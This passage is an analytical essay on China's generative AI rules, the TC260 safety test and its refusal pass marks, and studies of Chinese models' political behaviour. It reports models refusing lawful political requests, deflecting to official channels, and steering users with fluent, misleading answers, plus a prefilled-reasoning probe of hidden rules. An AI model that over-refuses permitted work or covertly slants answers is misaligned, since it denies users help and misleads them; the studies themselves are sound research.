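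Sheehan attributes the new rules to ChatGPT's leap in performance and the public interest that followed. The political clause was older, and he calls the draft's wording on core socialist values boilerplate. China Daily and the CAC were probably both reacting to ChatGPT. The warning may have added some pressure, but there is no evidence that it caused the rules. They would almost certainly have included the political duty without it. Counting articles about ChatGPT and ideology in the Chinese-language Party press before 11 April would test media influence better than one video does.

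### Who softened the draft?

The argument for competitiveness is more likely to have changed the text. Sheehan found scholars, companies and officials openly debating how to keep control of content without crushing a young industry. He says AI regulation is unusually open to argument because the questions are technical and no ministry has spent decades defending a position on them. Xi Jinping sets the general direction, but many provisions come from academics and think tanks.

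Sun and Zeng connect several revisions to comments from companies including Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime, and from research institutes linked to the industry ministry. This is a reasonable inference from what the companies asked for and what changed. The exemption for research, the softer duties on truth and the narrower filing requirement all eased burdens that developers had reason to fear. The final text also dropped a ban on profiling users from what they type. In Article 6, regulators promise shared computing resources and public platforms for training data, which people on both sides of the argument had wanted.

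Sun and Zeng also see a smaller role for the CAC in the final text, because six other bodies signed it. This is weaker evidence, since the CAC had also issued the drafts of the 2021 and 2022 rules alone and brought in other agencies for the final versions. However, the 2023 signatories included the science ministry and the state planning commission, which both promote AI development and had signed neither of the earlier sets of rules.

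Regulators thus responded to the competitiveness argument by easing the rules on research, accuracy and procedure, but they made no substantive concessions on ideology. Companies still had to keep their chatbots' output within the Party line, though they no longer had to guarantee that it was true.

### What a provider files and tests

The Interim Measures set no pass mark for the assessment under Article 17. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, provided one on 29 February 2024 in a technical document, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes the document as setting a clear standard for the assessment. A national standard later replaced the document as the main reference. China issued the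 new standard on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November, according to CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

Under the 2024 document, a provider submits an assessment report when it files, marking each requirement as met, not met or not applicable, with evidence. A company that assesses itself needs signatures from its legal representative, the person responsible for the safety assessment and the person responsible for checking legality. These can be the same person in some cases, but a named senior person is always accountable.

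Both versions list 31 risks. Eight are violations of the core socialist values, ranging from inciting subversion and separatism to pornography and false information. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven concern the rights of other people, including privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical advice.

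Providers also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords for finding forbidden material, and update it weekly. The list should include at least 200 keywords for each of the eight political and content risks and 100 for each kind of discrimination. Those minimums total 2,500, so providers decide what most of the keywords cover.

The tests use samples, with the same pass marks in both versions:

| What testers check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
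|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions about all 31 risks | 1,000 from a bank of 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of 500 | No more than 5% refused |

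The 2024 document contains no sample questions, because providers write their own. The questions to refuse would plausibly include a request for a slogan supporting Xinjiang independence, and the questions to answer would plausibly include one about the region's geography. The bank of questions to answer must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", so a chatbot that avoids every question about China cannot pass. It has to give acceptable answers, as public opinion guidance requires.

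A model can meet these pass marks with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000, so a chatbot that had passed every test could still give the Xinjiang answer. But Article 14 applies to each illegal answer that the provider discovers after launch.

In the 2024 document, the sizes of the keyword list and question banks are also only recommendations, and missing one does not affect the overall result. The 2025 standard puts them in an annex "for reference". Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a compliance company, lists the whole standard as recommended rather than mandatory. But the standard's introduction says it supports filing, so a company that ignored it would risk not getting its chatbot approved.

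Some of the companies that take the test helped write it. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud were among the drafting organisations for both versions, and DeepSeek joined them for the 2025 standard. Zhang Linghan, a legal scholar whom Sheehan identified in 2023 as a notable voice in the debate, is a named drafter of both.

Officials also audit companies in person. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes a press report in which an employee of a Hangzhou AI company describes a CAC team auditing it at its office. The company failed the first time without a clear reason, asked other companies what to do, and passed on the second attempt after what the employee called "a bit of guessing and adjusting". One anonymous account cannot show how common this is, but unclear reasons for failure would push companies to censor more than the written rules require.

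The Wall Street Journal brought the test to wider attention in December 2025, when *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule* (Woo, 2025) reported that China had formalised rules in November requiring chatbots to pass an ideological test before release. Telecomlive's summary of the Journal's reporting, *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, describes a 2,000-question exam, a requirement to refuse at least 95% of sensitive prompts, and agencies that coach companies to pass. The summary combines two separate tests. The 2,000 questions are the bank for checking answers, which has a 90% pass mark, while the 95% requirement applies to a different bank of questions to refuse. These numbers had already appeared in the February 2024 document, before the rules were formalised in November 2025.

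Woo also reported that officials did not want to regulate so heavily that China fell behind the United States. The 2023 argument over regulation was evidently still going on inside the government.

### The rules in late 2026

The Interim Measures remain in force three years after China introduced them as temporary rules. In September 2026, Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) listed them in the current framework alongside rules from September 2025 that require labels on AI-generated content. It reported that a campaign against AI misuse had removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content and dealt with over 2,400 websites and apps. The campaign's stated targets were false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation and harm to minors, so these figures do not measure political censorship.

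Newer rules add duties for particular products. Interim measures on AI services that imitate human interaction took effect on 15 July 2026, and large developers had already begun switching off their AI characters, according to the Russian newspaper Российская газета's *Китай ужесточает контроль над ИИ* (2026). China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes the year's stricter enforcement to labelling requirements and rules for specific sectors.

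This tightening fits a pattern that Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes, in which China's leaders favour growth when they feel technologically vulnerable and reassert ideological control when they feel strong. The softening of the April draft also fits the pattern, since ChatGPT had just shown how far behind Chinese companies were. The test for chatbots fits less well, because its pass marks stayed the same between 2024 and 2025 while Chinese models were catching up.

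The State Council, China's cabinet, announced in June 2023 that it would begin preparing a general AI law, which Chinese scholars expected to build on the existing rules. Sun and Zeng point out that a model law proposed by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences does not appear to be limited to services for the public. A similar law could bring research and internal use back under regulation, undoing one of the main concessions that developers gained in 2023.

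## What later Chinese models show about control and competitiveness

Chinese companies have built strong models despite three years under the Interim Measures. In late 2026 the most capable models are still American, but the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify, are Chinese and only some months behind. The filing procedure has not stopped new releases either. *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project study by Colville, Yang and colleagues, reports that the number of models the CAC approved for public use rose by 34% between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2025.

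### Does political control weaken models?

Many developers abroad use Chinese models. In the first half of 2025, Alibaba's Qwen family was the starting point for 39% of the adapted models that developers published on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. By September, Qwen's total downloads had passed those of Llama, from the American company Meta. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had more than 9.5 million downloads in October and November 2025, and developers built over 2,800 other models on it.

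American companies also use Chinese open-weight models. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives named Airbnb and DoorDash among the adopters. Their report described the models as cheap, effective and easy to customise, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairmen had no reason to overstate the models' strengths, since they regard this use as a security risk and want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work.

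A country that censors its chatbots can evidently make competitive ones, which several critics doubted in 2023. Censorship may still have made the models worse, since nobody knows how good Qwen would be if Alibaba had never had to fit it to the Party's line. The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison is between two models from DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company. Colville and colleagues found almost no political guidance in R1-Zero and some of the highest levels in R1-0528, a later relative. However, DeepSeek changed much else between the two, so a difference in their test scores would not show how much the political guidance affected performance.

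Adoption abroad is a poor measure of how much political control hurts the competitiveness of Chinese models. The weights are free, and a developer who wants a model to write software may never ask it about Taiwan. The Chinese state has also subsidized the industry. A national AI fund set up in January 2025 holds 60 billion yuan, about US$8 billion, and Shanghai gives start-ups free data, free office space and cheaper computing power. Such support can mask commercial harm that companies would otherwise feel.

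US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China are a more obvious cause of the remaining gap than censorship, because training a leading model takes huge numbers of these chips. Chinese companies got around the restrictions partly by renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. Since 19 November 2026, an American rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

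According to unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026), Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models, expects that losing all overseas access would double the time between its major releases to a year or more. No comparable estimate exists for the effect of political control. Chips probably matter far more to the pace of development, but a Chinese company can complain about American rules much more freely than about Chinese ones.

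Chinese companies may also have made some of their progress by distilling American models, which means training their own models on the answers of stronger ones. An unnamed US official told Reuters, for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), that Washington considers this the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. To the extent that distillation helped, Chinese companies caught up by learning from models that never had to pass the CAC's tests, and their success would be weaker evidence of what China could achieve if every leading developer worked under the same controls.

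Political control has made Chinese models less useful for political tasks, including lawful ones, but there is no good evidence that it has made them worse at mathematics or programming.

### The same request about China and elsewhere

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, measured this with 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition. Each request came in three versions that were identical except for the names of the cities and the word for the government. One version was set in China, one in a foreign democracy and one in an invented place. The four Chinese models were DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max, Kimi K2.6 and ByteDance's Doubao. In English, the models refused these shares of the requests:

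| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi drew up a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city. For Chinese cities, it refused and pointed the user to official channels. General caution cannot explain the difference, because only the place had changed. The American models showed a smaller gap in the same direction, possibly because political organising in China can endanger the user.

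The Chinese models also refused more often when a request involved organising other people (60%, averaged over all three settings) than when it only expressed an opinion (33%). They even refused 54% of requests to organise people in support of the government. Earlier research found that Chinese censors had a similar priority, often leaving criticism online but removing posts that could lead to collective action.

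The models were less selective than those censors, refusing 42% of requests that criticised a government without trying to organise anyone. Yet when Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify such requests, three of the four correctly labelled them as harmless in this respect 95% of the time. The models could therefore distinguish these requests but did not use the distinction when deciding what to refuse. Developers who face heavy penalties and unclear rules may prefer to refuse too much, or training against other kinds of harm may have made the models refuse political requests as well. Either way, the Party loses some information, because officials learn about grievances and failed policies partly through criticism.

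In Chinese, the gap between requests about China and those about a foreign country shrank from 62 percentage points to about 20. Control may not have weakened, because the gap would also shrink if the models became more cautious about other countries. The models also deflected more often, for example by sending users to official channels without openly refusing. They deflected in 23% of their political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. Counting only open refusals therefore misses much of the control in Chinese, the language that matters most to the Party.

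The experiment shows that the models treat China differently, but it cannot show that the 2023 rules are the cause. Liu and colleagues also compared how often Chinese and American models refused political and non-political harmful requests. The Chinese models' refusal rate exceeded the American models' by 18 points more on political requests than on non-political ones, but with so few models this difference could easily be due to chance.

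### Answers that steer the reader

When a model refuses to answer, users at least know that something is missing. They get no such warning from steering, in which a model answers but leaves things out or presents them in the government's terms. Steering is also closer to the aim of public opinion guidance.

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, looked for suppression in DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. They collected 646 topics from China Digital Times, a site that archives censored Chinese articles. In February and March 2025, they asked DeepSeek, in Chinese, to comment on each as a social issue in China. For comparison, they used 20 topics unrelated to China.

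DeepSeek returned an error or a blank for 12 of the 646 topics. For another 72, or 11%, the reasoning contained keywords from the question but the final answer contained none of them. Neither happened with the 20 comparison topics. The omissions were most common on legal institutions, politics and history, and did not occur on technology or the environment.

On the remaining 562 sensitive topics, DeepSeek gave an answer that was at least nominally about the question. These answers shouldn't all be counted as failures of control, because the censors had removed particular articles on these topics but didn't necessarily forbid every mention. An answer can also contain all the right keywords and still follow the Party's line, so the count misses subtler steering.

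Qiu and colleagues also tried to detect this by giving R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model and comparing that model's answer with R1's. R1's answers used words such as "innovation" and "enhance" more often, which the researchers read as traces of propaganda because People's Daily favours them. This is weak evidence, because those words are also common in company reports.

In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured refusal and steering separately. They tested nine open-weight models that can interpret images, seven of them Chinese, in 21,708 trials in Chinese and English. Most trials asked a model to describe a politically sensitive image, and the others asked about a person or event by name. Two American AI models then judged whether each answer advanced the Chinese government's account against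 the documented facts. One flagged answer described the tanks near Tiananmen Square in 1989 as a military parade.

Four generations of Qwen gave the most striking result:

| Model | Refused | Steered towards the official account |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that censorship is moving from refusals to fluent, misleading answers. The trend in Qwen is large, but it comes from one company, whose models also changed in size and design. The typical answer also became about four times as long, which gave the later models more room to say something a judge would flag.

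The difference between countries is less certain. One AI judge found that the Chinese models steered in 12.9% of trials and the two others in 4.0%, a ratio of about 3.2 to 1. The second judge and a panel of human experts found a ratio of about 1.6 to 1, and the gap was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The experts often disagreed about what counted as steering. Both AI judges missed more than half of the cases that most of the experts flagged, so the true rates are probably higher.

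None of these experiments measured whether steered answers change what readers believe. Colville and colleagues acknowledge that people who see facts and propaganda side by side might accept both or reject both.

### A filter on the service or a trained habit?

A company can control what its chatbot says by filtering questions and answers on its own website or app, or by training the model to respond in certain ways. Someone who downloads the model and runs it elsewhere avoids the company's filter but still gets the trained behaviour.

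Qwen3 Max shows signs of control through both a filter on the service and training. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) reports that some questions about Taiwan produced only an error message, which suggests a filter. To others, the model replied that Taiwan was "an inalienable part of China", which looks like training. Liu and colleagues' experiment could not separate the two because it counted blocks by the service as refusals.

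Colville and colleagues compared two versions of Moonshot's Kimi-K2-Thinking. The downloadable version kept close to the government's position on Xinjiang, Taiwan and religious freedom. The version on Kimi's international website could search the internet, and on some of the same subjects it gave balanced answers that cited sources such as Human Rights Watch. On others it began to answer and then replaced the text with a refusal, as a filter would. The downloadable version's answers show that removing such a filter does not necessarily remove the bias toward the government's position.

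The slant can also survive when foreign companies adapt a Chinese model. Abeja, a Japanese company with a government grant, built a model on Qwen2.5. When Colville and colleagues used the Japanese name for the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, the model acknowledged Japanese control. When they added the Chinese name, it claimed that the islands had belonged to China since ancient times. NurAI, a Malaysian chatbot for Muslim users built on DeepSeek, gave a balanced answer about Taiwan's history, but it replied with Beijing's territorial claim when the testers put a stray apostrophe in the question.

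They tested models from ten companies, including some foreign firms that build on Chinese models, and found none completely free of official guidance. This is a demanding standard because a model fails it with one slanted answer. The study gives examples rather than rates, and the testers generally repeated a question three times only when they doubted the first answer.

Some of its evidence about hidden instructions is also weak. To reveal the rules behind a Qwen3 model's answers, the testers wrote the start of the model's reasoning, which said it had to remember what its training had taught it to say about China. The model continued with a list of rules, beginning with one to keep the answer positive. It may have invented these rules to fit the opening.

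The examples still show Chinese political positions reaching users in Japan and Malaysia, though the Interim Measures never required this. Developers probably find it easier to release the model they have already prepared for the CAC than to train a second one for foreigners.

### Do American models have a slant of their own?

China Daily complained in 2023 about an American chatbot, so a fair test requires asking American and Chinese models the same questions. In February 2026, Ko asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan, in English and in the traditional Chinese used in Taiwan. The six Chinese models scored between 0 and 6 out of 10 in each language, and the ten American models scored between 5 and 10. France's Mistral Large 3 scored 4 in Chinese and 3 in English, below the best Chinese model.

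Ko is a member of Taiwan's legislature, and the scoring reflects Taiwan's position. To pass a question, an answer had to acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government, and the first question asked the model to introduce Taiwan "as a country". An answer that neutrally set out both governments' claims could fail. Chen and Sun's study of ChatGPT had the same fault in the other direction, treating balanced answers as concealed Western bias. Only two of the 17 models, both from OpenAI, passed Ko's test overall, because that required full marks in both languages. The six Chinese models' scores are therefore more informative than the fact that they all failed.

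Those scores show that American and Chinese models differ on Taiwan in the direction the Party would expect. But they aren't evidence that American models follow US policy, since Washington has no formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan and does not recognise it as a state.

Ko found that DeepSeek Chat scored 5 in Chinese and 1 in English, and suggests that its developers may have tuned it to spread Beijing's views abroad. A simpler explanation may be that traditional characters lead a model towards text from Taiwan, and Ko did not test the simplified characters used on the mainland. Ko also says that 15 of the 17 models showed a language bias, but only 12 had different scores in the two languages.

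Several American models leaned slightly towards Beijing when tested in Chinese. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 both scored 10 in English and 8 in Chinese, although a difference of two questions could be chance. Yang and colleagues ran far more trials and found the same pattern. The two models from outside China steered towards the official Chinese account in 1.6% of English trials and 6.4% of Chinese ones. NewsGuard's 2023 test of ChatGPT found a similar pattern. For users who write in Chinese, American models are a less reliable channel for American views than China Daily feared.

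Liu and colleagues cite *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, by Buyl and colleagues, as evidence that models from different parts of the world take different ideological positions. Ko summarises a 2026 comparison by Peng and colleagues of 43 models from the United States, Europe, China and the Middle East, most of which leaned left or centre-left. That lean is hard to equate with the US government's line, which changes with elections.

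The best support for China Daily's theory of planted articles comes from research on state media. Liu and colleagues report that Waight and colleagues found state-controlled media in models' training data, and that exposure to it made answers more favorable to the leaders and institutions it promotes. So a government can influence a chatbot through what it publishes. But this evidence concerns state-controlled media, and China has far more of it than the United States.

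### From foreign threat to propaganda tool

Party newspapers soon began to treat this influence as an opportunity. In January 2024 Study Times, published by the school that trains senior Party officials, carried a commentary by Li Chunyan urging propaganda officials to make better use of the technology behind ChatGPT. Cai reports in *Beijing must harness AI to boost China’s image on the ‘global stage’* that Li thought this was important for China's discourse power. Li also wanted closer checks on AI-generated content to make up for defects in its values.

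Cai's *Beijing’s official messaging needs AI, algorithms to counter Western media* describes a full page that People's Daily gave the idea that November. Tang Jingtai, a journalism professor at Fudan University, proposed using algorithms to slip suitable content into foreign readers' daily feeds, where it would seem "less foreign and more natural". China Daily had accused the United States of wanting to use AI in much the same way. The People's Daily articles were advice from experts, so they show what the Party was willing to print but not whether its agencies acted on it.

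Officials kept worrying about ideology at home, though they sometimes played it down for foreigners. In 2025 the CAC published a framework on AI safety in Chinese and English. Colville and colleagues found that the Chinese text listed ideological security among the things illegal AI content could threaten, while the English text left the phrase out.

The clearest recent warning came in September 2026 from Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, in the CAC's own journal. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen listed six major risks from AI and put the threat to political, institutional and ideological security first. Chen is a far more powerful source than the China Daily video, and he was worried about a different danger, "hostile forces" using generative AI to produce political rumours cheaply and in bulk. He named two American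 models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as examples of growing hacking ability, but did not say that anyone had used them against China.

A slanted answer from ChatGPT reaches the person who asked for it, so China can limit the damage by blocking ChatGPT. But mass-produced rumours can come from any capable model, including a Chinese one that someone has downloaded and modified. The filing procedure offers little protection against such rumours, and China's success with open-weight models makes them harder to prevent.

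In a translation by Cowhig (2026), Chen calls innovation "the primary driving force" and security "the baseline requirement", and he does not propose slowing AI development. China Daily, which had warned about ChatGPT three and a half years earlier, covered his article in *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) and presented risk control as a way to keep AI development healthy and orderly.
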